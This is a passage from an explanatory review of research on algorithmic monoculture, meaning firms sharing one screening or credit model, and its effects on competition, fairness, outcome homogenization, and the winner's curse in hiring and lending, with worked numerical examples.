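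They also argue that a monoculture need not be less accurate than a polyculture, because one algorithm could combine the information in separate algorithms. To test this, they simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each individual estimate of a candidate had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one market all firms shared a single estimate of each candidate, in another each firm had its own, and in the third all firms used the average of those separate estimates. The averaged estimates led to the best hires, followed closely by the separate estimates and, somewhat further back, the single shared estimate. The order was the same whether firms hired one after another or all at once.

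Pooling improves accuracy because averaging cancels out independent errors. With an error of 0.5, real differences between candidates make up 80% of the variation in scores. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the error to 0.1 and raises that share to 99%. But this only works if the errors are independent, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all 25 estimates. Pooling then raises the share from 80% to only 88%, and the remaining error is almost entirely shared. A pooled algorithm would therefore mainly remove mistakes that competitors could have corrected anyway.

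They also doubt that anyone would build the pooled algorithm. One firm might give candidates a personality test and another might look at their social media. Collecting both kinds of data costs money, and either may add little to the other.

### What new information costs

The same doubt applies to the newcomer. The entry argument shows at most that a newcomer would earn less from exploiting a shared error than it would spend on finding and exploiting it. If a new test costs a lot to develop and validate, a large error can last for years because no single firm would profit from correcting it.

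Whether a firm gains from developing a better test depends on its size. A test that costs 500,000 to develop and adds 2,000 in value per hire pays for itself after 250 hires. A big retailer can easily hire that many people, but a company that hires five people a year would need 50 years. A vendor could spread the cost over many small clients, but those clients would then share the new test's errors.

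The advantage also has to last long enough to pay for the test. In the model of *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission* (2025), two identical firms with equal access to tests choose how to test candidates and whom to accept. If testing made them a profit, either firm could accept slightly more people and draw all the candidates away from the other. They therefore end up with the same profits as if they could learn nothing about anyone. Tests are free in the model, but if they had a price, neither firm would recover it. A firm that is the only one with the test does better, so how much it gains depends on how long it can keep rivals from copying the test.

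A better shared model also makes private information less valuable. In Hedden and Raghavan's set-up, the uncertainty left about a candidate (the variance of the true value) after several independent estimates is

1 / (1 + the sum of 1/error² over the estimates)

After one shared estimate with an error of 0.5, the remaining uncertainty is 0.20, and a second estimate with the same error would cut it to 0.11. If the shared model's error falls to 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.06, and a second estimate with an error of 0.5 would only cut it to 0.05. The second estimate then reduces uncertainty by about an eighth as much as before, but costs the same.

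Financial markets may show a similar effect. According to *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), an investor whose AI forecasts more from public records may put less weight on a private clue, so prices can carry less private information. But a better forecast also makes the investor see less risk and take larger positions, which can mean trading more on the clue. The paper gives the conditions under which the first effect is stronger.

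These are averages, and they may not hold for errors about one group. If the shared model is excellent overall but badly wrong about foreign-trained applicants, a second opinion on those applicants is worth as much as ever. But a firm that judges the value of a second opinion by the model's overall accuracy will conclude that it isn't worth buying.

### Interviewing people whom rivals ignore

A firm can profit from choosing differently from its competitors even without new information. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, assume a monoculture and ask whom firms should interview. All firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview a limited share of applicants and wants to hire as many as possible. An applicant with several offers picks one at random.

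Suppose two firms can each interview 200 of 1,000 applicants, whose scores are their chances of passing an interview and are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both firms interview the top 200, and anyone who passes one interview passes the other, they hire 180 people between them. If they split the top 400, they hire 320. Self-interest can lead firms to split the applicants, because an applicant whom both interview is worth at most half a hire to each, while one with a score of 0.6 whom nobody else interviews is worth 0.6 of a hire. With more firms, the best plan can be to interview the top tenth and third tenth of applicants and skip the second.

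When each firm can interview only a few people, the gain over all firms pursuing the same top-scoring applicants approaches a factor equal to the number of firms. A central planner would do little better, since the price of anarchy was below 1.15 in every case Baek and colleagues calculated. The gain is larger if applicants agree on which employers are more attractive, because the less attractive firms then focus on people the others pass over. In one example with 15 firms, this raises the share of applicants who find a job from 55% to 61%.

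So competition does get some people hired whom a naive reading of the shared scores would leave out. But the firms are avoiding competition for the same candidates, and they take the scores to be correct. In the two-firm example, neither firm interviews anyone with a score below 0.6. If the model gives 0.5 to a woman whose real chance of passing is 0.9, neither firm will interview her.

Firms may not manage even this much, because they can't see where their rivals are interviewing. Suppose a firm hires 10% of applicants from one group and 15% from another. Baek and colleagues calculate that it would need 80 interviews in each group to tell the two apart correctly 80% of the time, and 254 to do so 95% of the time. Rivals may also change their plans while the firm is doing these interviews. Baek and colleagues recommend that hiring platforms tell firms how many others are interviewing each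 applicant, which could solve the problem.

### When better models make rivals more alike

Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, study companies that compete to attract as many users as possible by making predictions about them. Each user chooses at random among the companies that predict correctly for him or her, or among all companies if none does.

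Suppose three companies answer a yes-or-no question, and the right answer is yes for 60% of users. If nothing distinguishes the users, the best single model answers yes to everyone and is wrong 40% of the time. But the companies won't all use that model, because one that answers no to everyone wins the 40% of users for whom no is right, instead of a third of the market. So two companies answer yes, one answers no, and every user finds a company that is right.

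Now suppose better data splits the users into two equal groups. The right answer is yes for 40% of the first group and 80% of the second. The best single model is now wrong only 30% of the time. In the first group, the companies still give different answers, and everyone finds a correct one. In the second, a company that said no would win 20% of users instead of the third it gets by saying yes, so all three say yes. That is wrong for 20% of the group, so the share of all users with a wrong answer rises from 0 to 10%, even though the best model has improved.

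With m equal companies, all of them make the same prediction about a group once its exceptions make up less than 1/m of it. With ten companies, a company can gain by serving exceptions that make up as little as 10% of a group. More competitors therefore help users, but better models can hurt them by leaving too few exceptions to be worth serving. Once all the companies agree, any further improvement reduces the number of wrong answers, so the harm isn't permanent. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated competition on image-recognition data. Features from newer networks made the best single model more accurate, but users of the competing models did no better and sometimes did worse.

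Small companies have more reason to differ from their rivals. If there are two companies and only 10% of undecided users would choose the smaller one, it wins 10% of a group by copying its rival. It therefore gains by serving the exceptions instead when they make up more than 10% of the group. This gives some support to the idea that newcomers will be the ones to correct a shared error. However, the model assumes that users know which company is right about them. A rejected applicant may know that she can do the job, but she can't easily find out which employer's software would rate her as qualified.

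### When firms gain from making the same mistakes

In all of the models above, a firm wants its rivals to be wrong where it is right. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a market where firms can prefer to make the same errors. Two firms sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount. A firm that charges a customer full price risks losing that customer to a rival that offers the discount. If both firms use the same algorithm, they quote each customer the same price, so neither can undercut the other.

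Suppose two firms each make a profit of 3 on a full-price sale and 1 on a discounted sale, and three quarters of customers would pay full price if necessary. When the firms' prices differ, only 10% of those customers pay the higher one. If the firms share a model that classifies 60% of customers correctly, each earns 0.90 per customer, compared with 0.89 if they use independent models that classify 70% correctly. Jo and colleagues show that sharing becomes more attractive to firms as customers switch more readily to the cheaper seller, and that customers are always worse off when the algorithms' errors are more alike.

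If one firm alone switches from the shared model to the better one, its profit falls from 0.90 to 0.82, because it now sometimes quotes full price while its rival offers the discount. So the firm with the more accurate independent model does worse, whereas the arbitrage argument depends on it doing better. If both firms start with the better independent models, neither gains by switching alone. The market could therefore settle with both firms using the shared model or both using independent ones.

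Jo and colleagues tested a version of this on US census data from California, in which two firms predict who earns more than $50,000. Each firm could use random forests, which were more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler type of model whose errors were more alike across firms. When the gap between full and discount prices was fairly wide and customers were sensitive to price, both firms made more money with logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy.

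Jo and colleagues limit their conclusions to pricing, and a firm that hires too few good people has no similar benefit to offset the mistake. Lending is closer to pricing, since an interest rate is a price set for one customer. If two lenders' models overestimate the same borrower's risk, both quote her a high rate, and neither loses her to the other. This is only an analogy, because Jo and colleagues' model has no defaults, while a lender that undercuts a rival has to consider whether the borrowers it attracts will repay.

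Firms that happen to choose the same model because it is the best available are unlikely to violate US antitrust law. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a firm's choice of a less accurate model to match a competitor as evidence of collusion, because the firm is giving up accuracy it would otherwise want.

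## Who is shut out when firms share an algorithm

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan find from a shared algorithm are small partly because a firm that misses a good candidate usually hires someone almost as good. The candidate can lose much more, especially if every other firm misses her too.

### The case against systemic rejection

Systemic rejection means that every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Creel and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, made the moral case against it in 2022. They argue that a manager who interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces will probably miss some good staff but doesn't wrong the people she ignores, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. (It would be different if she selected by race or sex, or had promised to use other criteria.) They think the case changes when most employers use one tool with the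 same quirk. Shutting someone out of a large part of working life, or of credit, needs a justification, and a tool that is bad at finding good workers provides none. A tool that is good at it provides some, but perhaps not enough if the exclusion is nearly total. Standard fairness tests can miss the problem because they compare groups, and the people a tool misjudges may have nothing else in common.

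Such quirks can come from accidents in the data. If the few Williams College graduates in a lender's records happened to default, a model trained on those records may mark down every later applicant from Williams. Other vendors' models trained on the same records may have the same quirk, so breaking up a dominant vendor might not help. Creel and Hellman propose adding randomness. In their example, two models each find nine of the ten qualified people among 1,000 applicants, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If the tool picks one of the models at random for each decision, both Juan and Alice will get through at some firms, and the employers lose nothing.

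Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, borrow Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision point that people must pass to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and strictly bars those who fail. Jain and colleagues argue that a severe bottleneck is a problem even if the test is legitimate. So a shared algorithm could be objectionable even if it made no mistakes, and a rival that hires misjudged people would not address that objection.

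### Measuring outcome homogenization

Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the same result from many decision-makers more often than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term for bad results and a way to measure it:

share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

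A failure can be a mistake or any rejection. The ratio is 1 if failures are independent. For two firms that share a model and wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, it is 0.2 / 0.04, or 5. For five such firms it is 625, so the ratio can be compared only between markets with similar numbers of firms.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether sharing components makes models fail on the same people. They trained models on German credit records and US census data to predict several things about each person, such as employment and health insurance. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models each trained on a separate sample. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates.

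The results for foundation models were mixed. On photos of celebrities, models built on CLIP, an early image model from OpenAI, had failures that coincided less than those of models trained from scratch on the photos. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photos. Failures coincided more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model. These tests are only a rough guide to hiring, because the models did different tasks (one detected earrings, another necklaces), whereas rival employers often ask the same question about an applicant.

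### A market with a fixed number of jobs

The ratio leaves out competition for jobs. If there are more applicants than jobs, some applicants won't get one, whatever the algorithms do. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) includes this competition in a model of a whole market.

Each applicant has a true value that is the same for every firm, but firms see only an estimate, which is the true value plus a random error. In a monoculture all firms see the same estimate, and in a polyculture each firm has its own, with an independent error. Applicants differ in which firms they like best. The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current match. Each firm sets a cutoff and makes an offer to every applicant whose estimate is above it, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until every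 job is filled.

In a monoculture, where firms share one estimate of each applicant, an applicant gets a job if that estimate beats the cutoff. In a polyculture, where firms make separate estimates, only the highest one has to beat it. This gives applicants more chances, but firms respond by raising the cutoff, and the same number of people get jobs.

Peng and Garg simulate a market with 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 jobs. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each estimate can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. The cutoff works out at 0.50 in the monoculture and 0.96 in the polyculture, which gives these chances:

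| Applicant's true value | Monoculture: any job (always the first choice) | Polyculture: any job | Polyculture: first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Both markets leave 500 people without a job. In the monoculture, 125 of them belong to the better half of the applicants, compared with about 14 in the polyculture. The people who get jobs have an average value of 0.67 in the monoculture and 0.75 in the polyculture, which is almost the best possible.

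Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, a polyculture comes to select only the best applicants, even though each firm's estimates are no more accurate. With 25 estimates, nearly every applicant gets at least one that is close to 0.5 too high, so ranking applicants by their highest estimate puts them in nearly the right order. A monoculture doesn't improve with more firms. In the example, the shared algorithm's errors would have to be about one-ninth the size of the separate firms' errors to leave out as few good applicants. This effect is much larger than the one Kleinberg and Raghavan found.

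The result depends on the size of the errors as well as their independence. The theorem covers errors whose chance of being very large falls off faster than exponentially, as in a normal distribution. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough, the result reverses and a large polyculture fills its places at random. Suppose an estimate is more than x too high with probability 1/x, for any x above 1. With 1,000 independent firms and jobs for half the applicants, someone with a true value of 1 gets a job 50.01% of the time and someone with a true value of 0 gets one 49.99% of the time. The highest estimates all come from huge errors, which are as likely for weak applicants as for strong ones. One shared algorithm with the same errors does better, giving these two applicants jobs 65% and 39% of the time. A screening tool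 that applicants can occasionally fool completely might have errors like these.

### What applicants gain from a shared algorithm

In the monoculture, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. In the example, 500 people get their first choice in the monoculture and about 145 do in the polyculture. An applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of her favourite job and a 40% chance of no job in the monoculture. In the polyculture she is almost certain to get a job, but it probably won't be her favourite. Which is better for her depends on how badly she needs a job. When many applicants want the same employers, fewer can get their first choice in either market, but in Peng and Garg's simulations more applicants still got theirs under the shared algorithm.

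Hedden and Raghavan add that people with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay, although they say it is unclear how much this helps unemployed people. If having several offers does help, a shared error also widens the pay gap between the people it favours and the people it overlooks.

A monoculture also removes the advantage of sending many applications, because every firm sees the same estimate of an applicant. In the polyculture, an applicant worth 0.6 who applies to all 25 firms has a 98% chance of a job, but if she alone applies to only five, her chance falls to 53%. This advantage matters for fairness because applying can be expensive. US colleges charge up to $100 per application, and Peng and Garg cite figures showing that applicants who sent 15 or more through the Common App, a shared application form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.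 The advantage also makes selection worse in a polyculture, because weak applicants who apply widely can beat strong ones who apply to only a few places.

### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection that a shared algorithm shuts people out by pointing to the fixed number of jobs. They note that an applicant rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if both use the same algorithm. Once the first firm hires its top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list.

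Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. The firms know nothing about the algorithms in advance, so every ranking is equally likely. With one shared algorithm there are six possible rankings, and C misses out in the two that put C last, or one third. With two independent algorithms there are 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out in six where the first firm hires A and the second prefers B to C, and in six where the first firm hires B and the second prefers A to C, which is 12 of 36, also one third.

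The example shows that it's a mistake to compare the chance of coming last on one list with the chance of coming last on every list, because in a polyculture a candidate can come second on every list and still get no job. Hedden and Raghavan apply the same point to groups. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm shuts out a group of ten only if it ranks all ten at the bottom. Ninety separate algorithms would hardly ever all rank the same ten at the bottom, but many other combinations of rankings could still leave those ten without jobs.

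The equal odds depend on treating the rankings as random, but a shared error is not random. Suppose the shared algorithm always puts C last because C trained abroad. Then C misses out every time. If the second firm to hire switches to a ranking that is equally likely to favour either remaining candidate, C gets a job half the time, though one person still goes without. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a monoculture is more likely to shut out the whole group. They also describe the opposite case, where no algorithm has such a bias and only a polyculture could exclude a whole group, by accident. They don't think either case is obviously more realistic. The biased case is the relevant one for whether competition corrects a shared error.

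Hedden and Raghavan give a similar answer to the worry that a monoculture would leave the same people out year after year. If a shared ranking changes, so do the people at the bottom, whereas a polyculture can keep leaving out the same person. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B misses out, and would miss out again if both firms reversed their rankings the next year. Hedden and Raghavan also say that any decent algorithm will respond to new credentials and recent performance. This is probably true, but a mistake about where someone trained could last their whole career.

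### When the number of places isn't fixed

Hedden and Raghavan recognise that if firms accept everyone above a fixed score, a polyculture fills more places and leaves fewer people out. They doubt that firms often hire this way, and they extend their reply to lending because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend.

The earlier example of five firms that each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants can test this. Suppose 100,000 people would repay a loan, each wants one loan, and each can find any lender that approves them. The number who get a loan is then the smaller of the number of loans lenders can fund and the number of people at least one lender approves.

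| Loans the five lenders can fund | Borrowers served, one shared model | Borrowers served, five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 90,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
| 120,000 | 80,000 | 99,968 |

So the reply works when money is scarce but fails once lenders can fund more loans than the shared model approves. Lenders seem closer to the second situation in normal times. A bank that runs out of borrowers it trusts can buy bonds or return money to shareholders, and one that finds more good borrowers can often raise more funds. The fixed pool better describes a credit crunch. Hedden and Raghavan also mention that a homeowner usually can't take out a second mortgage on the same house, but this doesn't limit how many people get a loan.

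When lenders use independent models, more people who will default can also get loans. If each lender wrongly approves 10% of these people, 10% of them can borrow when all the lenders share a model, but 41% can get a loan from at least one of five lenders using independent models. Whether independent models are better overall then depends on how costly the defaults are.

In hiring, this reply holds only if firms lower their cutoff. In Peng and Garg's example, firms that share an algorithm fill all 500 jobs only because the cutoff falls from 0.96 to 0.50. If they switched from separate algorithms to a shared one but kept the 0.96 cutoff, they would fill about 145. An employer with vacancies would surely lower its standards eventually, but it may take months, or it may decide that nobody suitable applied. Hedden and Raghavan treat searches that fail because firms pursue the same candidates as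 a small caveat. In Baek and colleagues' two-firm example, however, firms that interviewed the same people hired little more than half as many as firms that divided the candidates between them.

The number of jobs may also depend on who is hired. Peng and Garg assume that firms would rather fill a job than leave it empty, and they suggest studying whether poor matches lead firms to offer fewer positions later. In their example, the people hired in the monoculture are worth about 11% less on average. If some of them are worth less than their wages, firms would have reason to create fewer jobs.

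### When fair lenders are unfair together

A shared model can also harm one group even if each lender passes a fairness test. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) uses a common test called equal opportunity. A lender passes if, among people who would repay, it approves the same share of each group.

The first example has two lenders and two groups of borrowers. Each lender has plenty of its own data on group 1 and trains its own model, but neither has enough data on group 2, so both buy the same model for that group from a third party. If every model wrongly rejects 10% of the people who would repay, both lenders pass the test, because each rejects 10% of those people in each group.

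If the lenders' own models err independently, only 1% of good borrowers in group 1 are rejected by both lenders. In group 2, where the lenders use the same model, 10% are. A good borrower in group 2 is therefore ten times as likely to find no loan, but a regulator that checked each lender separately would see nothing wrong.

The general formula covers errors that partly overlap. If the lenders' error rates are β₁ and β₂, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions on the good borrowers in a group, the chance that both reject one of them is

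β₁β₂ + ρ × √(β₁(1 − β₁)) × √(β₂(1 − β₂))

With both error rates at 10%, the chance that both firms err is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. Error rates are the same for both groups, so their chances differ only because their correlations differ. More accurate models shrink this gap. At an error rate of 2%, the gap between full correlation and none is just under 2 percentage points.

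These figures assume that a borrower needs one offer and gains nothing from a second. In an appendix, Gradwohl and colleagues let the second offer have some value, for instance because the borrower can choose the lower interest rate. Under the shared model, fewer people in group 2 get any offer but more get two, so the gap narrows as the second offer becomes more valuable. It disappears if two offers are worth twice as much as one.

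Making each lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of good borrowers in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and 10% of good borrowers in each group are rejected by both. Each lender's error rates differ between the groups, but good borrowers in both groups are equally likely to get a loan. Each lender then lowers its error rate for group 1 to 10% by approving a random half of the group 1 applicants its model rejects. If the lenders draw independently, only 2.5% of good borrowers in group 1 are now rejected by both, compared with 10% in group 2. Each lender now has equal error rates for the two groups, but good borrowers in group 2 are less likely to get a loan.

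To see how often this might happen, Gradwohl and colleagues simulated pairs of competing lenders with data on about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They compared people with and without a mortgage because the public data don't give race or sex. When they trained the models on 100,000 loans, adjusting each lender for fairness made the joint outcome less fair in 16% to 30% of runs in the three set-ups where both lenders served everyone. With only 300 loans, it did so in nearly 80% of runs. The size of the effect is less striking. In the one run they describe in detail, the gap between the two groups rose from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points. The data also leave out people who never got a loan, whom shared rejections would affect most.

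In the original example, the two lenders overlook ten times as large a share of good borrowers in group 2 as in group 1, but a third lender would probably have trouble identifying the ones they miss in group 2. The first two bought the same model because they had too little data on group 2, and a newcomer would probably have even less.

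## What a rival needs to profit from a shared error

A third lender with enough data on group 2 would still have to profit from lending to that group's overlooked borrowers. That depends on whether the rival has information the shared model lacks, whether it can learn about applicants every lender rejects, whether the rejected applicants who come to it are worth lending to, whether it can keep what it gains, and whether its money lasts as long as the error does.

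### Lending to people everyone else rejected

Suppose all the lenders in a market use one credit model, which has rejected 1,000 applicants. A repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 50, so a loan is worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above 83%. The model was wrong to reject 300 of the applicants, who would repay 95% of the time and earn a lender 7 each on average. The other 700 would repay 70% of the time and cost a lender 8 each on average.

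A rival that lends to all of them gains 2,100 on the first group and loses 5,600 on the second, for a net loss of 3,500. Knowing that there are 300 mistakes doesn't help a lender that can't tell which people the model misjudged. Now suppose the rival has a signal that leads it to approve 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It makes 240 good loans and 140 bad ones, and earns 1,680 − 1,120 = 560. If it had approved 380 of these people at random, it would have lost 1,330 on average.

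The rival has to screen all 1,000 applicants to find its 380, so it makes no profit if screening costs more than 0.56 per applicant. If its signal is equally accurate for both groups, the signal must also be right at least 73% of the time for the rival to break even before screening costs.

### Information the shared model lacks

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to run the same algorithm again on the same data. To measure how much this helps, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) calculates the chance that several firms' models, all trained on one dataset, are wrong about the same person. (Kleinberg here is Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2021 paper.) That chance depends on why a model errs.

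One possible reason is that the data contain nobody like her. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a small, well-qualified group. A dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no one from the group, and then every model trained on it may reject everyone in the group, however many models there are. Only more data helps, and it takes about 4,600 records to cut the chance of missing the group to 1%.

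The other possible reason is chance in training, since many algorithms make random choices as they learn. In that case new runs help. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about an applicant 5% of the time, and that when trained on two different datasets with the same random choices, it gives her the same verdict 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' bound then implies that for at least 90% of datasets, five fresh runs will all be wrong about her at most 0.032% of the time. But algorithms this stable need a lot of data, and they conclude that it is usually more efficient to give each firm a separate share of the records.

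A shared foundation model adds another common source of error. Suppose one foundation model in ten misjudges a certain kind of applicant 90% of the time after a firm adapts it, and the rest do so 10% of the time. If five firms independently adapt five different foundation models, the chance that they all misjudge such an applicant is about 0.02%. If they all adapt the same one, the chance is 5.9%, roughly 300 times as high.

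A rival that buys the same model and adjusts it will probably reject most of the same 300 good borrowers. It needs a different kind of evidence, such as rent payments for a lender or a work sample for an employer. The law restricts what evidence lenders' models may use.

### Learning about people whom everyone rejects

Lenders and employers never learn how the people they rejected would have done, a problem called one-sided feedback. If everyone uses the same model, nobody has records of how the people it rejects perform, so a rival can't buy or borrow that data.

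Old records can also mislead a firm that tries to correct for their bias. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, considers a firm that trains a screening model on the decisions of a prejudiced manager. The records list applicants' paper qualifications but not what the manager noticed in interviews. If the firm trains the model to predict whom the manager would hire, it copies his prejudice. If the firm instead trains it on how the people he hired turned out, the model overrates members of the disadvantaged group. The manager hired them only if they were exceptionally impressive in interviews, so their results make others in the group with similar paper qualifications look better than they are.

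Both errors grow with the manager's prejudice. Jin proves that the firm earns more from the second model if the manager was only mildly prejudiced, but more from the copy if he was very prejudiced. The analysis covers only one firm, but it suggests that a rival can't always profit by training on outcomes recorded in a badly distorted market.

Alternatively, the rival can run the kind of random trial that Sarah Bana recommends to employers. In the lending example, 200 loans to randomly chosen rejects would lose 700 on average. If the rival learns enough from these loans to build the signal that earns 560 per 1,000 applicants, it recovers the loss during the second thousand applicants, not counting screening costs. But if the model's low ratings have already discouraged people from acquiring skills, a trial may only confirm those ratings.

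Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture, but they call its failure to explore perhaps the most compelling one. In their simulation, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, each picking the option with the better record so far. With shared learning, each person sees all the earlier results, while with separate learning, people see only their own group's. Both versions start with the same few trials of each option. Hedden and Raghavan then check whether the combined results show the better option ahead. Shared learning failed this test more often than separate learning, and adding more groups made failure rarer.

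A good option can have bad luck early on, and once everyone abandons it, nobody collects the results that would show it is good. Separate groups have separate luck, and if some settle on one option and some on the other, their combined records will eventually show which is better. Suppose each group has a 30% chance of settling permanently on the worse option. In the long run, shared learning then fails 30% of the time, while five separate groups all fail only 0.24% of the time.

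This supports the arbitrage argument, since a group that happens to stay with the better option has found something the others missed. But the groups that settled on the worse option still don't know it is worse. The simulation also lets any number of people choose the same option, whereas an employee can usually work for only one firm.

Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation in which firms hired from 100 candidates for 200 rounds and no two firms could hire the same candidate in a round. Competition for candidates forced firms to try people lower on their lists, but firms with separate starting information still lost less output than firms that shared it. A central system that pooled all the firms' starting information lost much less than either. The simulation assumed that all firms saw how every hire turned out, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic. Sharing results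 this way would also make it hard for a firm to profit from a discovery, because its competitors would learn of it too.

A shared model can still explore. Large platforms already show some results that they expect to be worse, in order to learn about them, and a little randomness or a few users who like taking risks can provide enough exploration. Hedden and Raghavan also cite work by Li, Raymond and Bergman on interview and hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. An algorithm that gave candidates extra credit for being hard to predict chose a more demographically diverse group than algorithms that ranked candidates by estimated quality alone.

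### The winner's curse

Whoever accepts a case that others turned down tends to have overestimated it, a problem called the winner's curse. Suppose the rival had tested its signal on ordinary applicants, 90% of whom are good borrowers. The loans it approved would have earned 6.6 each on average. Among the 1,000 rejects, only 30% are good, and loans approved using the same signal earn 1.5 each on average. A rival that expects to earn 6.6 per loan will pay too much for screening or charge too little interest.

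Competition makes this worse. Suppose a second lender arrives with a signal as accurate as the first's but independent of it, and people rejected by one lender apply to the other. Together they lend to 288 of the 300 good borrowers and 252 of the 700 bad ones. They gain 2,016 on the good borrowers and lose 2,016 on the bad ones, leaving no profit. If the second lender had bought the same signal, the two would have shared the 560 profit that the first lender made alone.

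Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, showed this effect in a model of banks with imperfect, independent tests. The more banks there are, the more applicants pass at least one test, and the less creditworthy the average borrower becomes. If higher interest rates raised earnings on repaid loans from 10 to 12 and no borrower left, a single rival's profit would rise from 560 to about 1,210. But Broecker found that when all banks charge the same rate, each has a reason to undercut the others, because a lower rate attracts better borrowers.

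Lenders have a reason to share even a poor model, because a bad borrower rejected by one bank can apply to others. *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer 1997) compares 20 banks that each use an independent test with 20 banks that all use the same one. If each independent test is right 90% of the time, a bad borrower who keeps applying has an 88% chance of getting a loan from at least one bank. A shared test that is right only 53.2% of the time gives the same rate of loan losses.

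Profits also depend on how many good borrowers a test turns away. In one of Shaffer's examples, 80% of applicants are good borrowers, who always repay, bad borrowers repay half of what they owe, and the interest rate is 10%. A shared test that is right 53.5% of the time is then as profitable as independent tests. If instead 90% of applicants are good and bad borrowers repay 80% of what they owe, the shared test has to be right 89.7% of the time to be as profitable. Sharing a test is therefore more attractive in recessions, when more people default.

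However, a monoculture makes the winner's curse milder for a lone rival with its own test. Suppose good and bad borrowers are equally common and every test is right 90% of the time. After one rejection, 1 in 10 rejected applicants is a good borrower. After five independent rejections, only about 1 in 59,000 is. But if the five lenders share a test, their five rejections give no more information than one, and 1 in 10 is still good. A rival that knows its competitors share a model can therefore give a string of rejections much less weight than if their tests were independent.

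Shaffer also looked for the curse in US bank records. A new bank attracts people whom existing banks have rejected over several years, so it should have more bad loans. In quarterly data on all US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, loan losses were below average in a bank's first year, roughly double those of mature banks in years three to six, and still clearly higher in years seven to nine. Inexperience could also produce this pattern, though Shaffer thinks that unlikely because regulators require new banks to have experienced staff.

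Among nearly 3,000 mature banks in 1990, loan losses were higher in cities with more banks, although the number of banks and the other factors studied explained less than 2% of the variation. The effect was clear for commercial loans but absent for consumer loans. The theory would predict this difference if lenders judged consumers using the same credit-bureau data, but there could be other explanations, such as lenders competing nationally for credit card customers. More recent research by Cesare Fracassi, described in Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*, found that interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher for every six additional banks in a county, and linked this to the winner's curse.

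Banks can also cause the problem for one another, deliberately or not, by investing in information. Gorton and He (2005) argue in *Bank Credit Cycles* that what one bank learns privately about borrowers can hurt rival lenders through the winner's curse, and that banks' choices about how much to learn can produce periodic credit crunches. A rival could be hurt in the same way if its competitors add their own checks to the shared model, because some of the good borrowers would already have loans by the time the rival sees them.

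### Keeping the gain

When a rival accepts someone, other firms learn that she is worth having. Suppose the lender in the example spends 500 on screening and expects a profit of 60. A second lender waits to see who gets an offer, then offers those people slightly better terms. If it wins half of them, it earns almost 280 without screening anyone, while the first lender loses 220. In Petriconi's *Bank Competition, Information Choice and Inefficient Lending Booms*, banks expect borrowers to use one lender's offer to bargain with another, so they screen less and lend too freely. More competition between banks makes this problem worse.

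Employers face the same difficulty. A firm that gives unknown workers a chance pays for the mistakes, and other firms can then hire the successes. Amanda Pallais studied this problem experimentally in an online labour market. *Job Discrimination, Market Forces and the Invisibility Hypothesis* (Milgrom 1984; published with Sharon Oster in 1987) describes how a firm can protect its gain by hiding how good its workers are. Other employers can't easily see the skills of disadvantaged workers, but a promotion reveals those skills. Firms therefore profit by keeping talented disadvantaged workers in low-level jobs, where those workers earn less than equally able colleagues and gain less from investing in their own skills.

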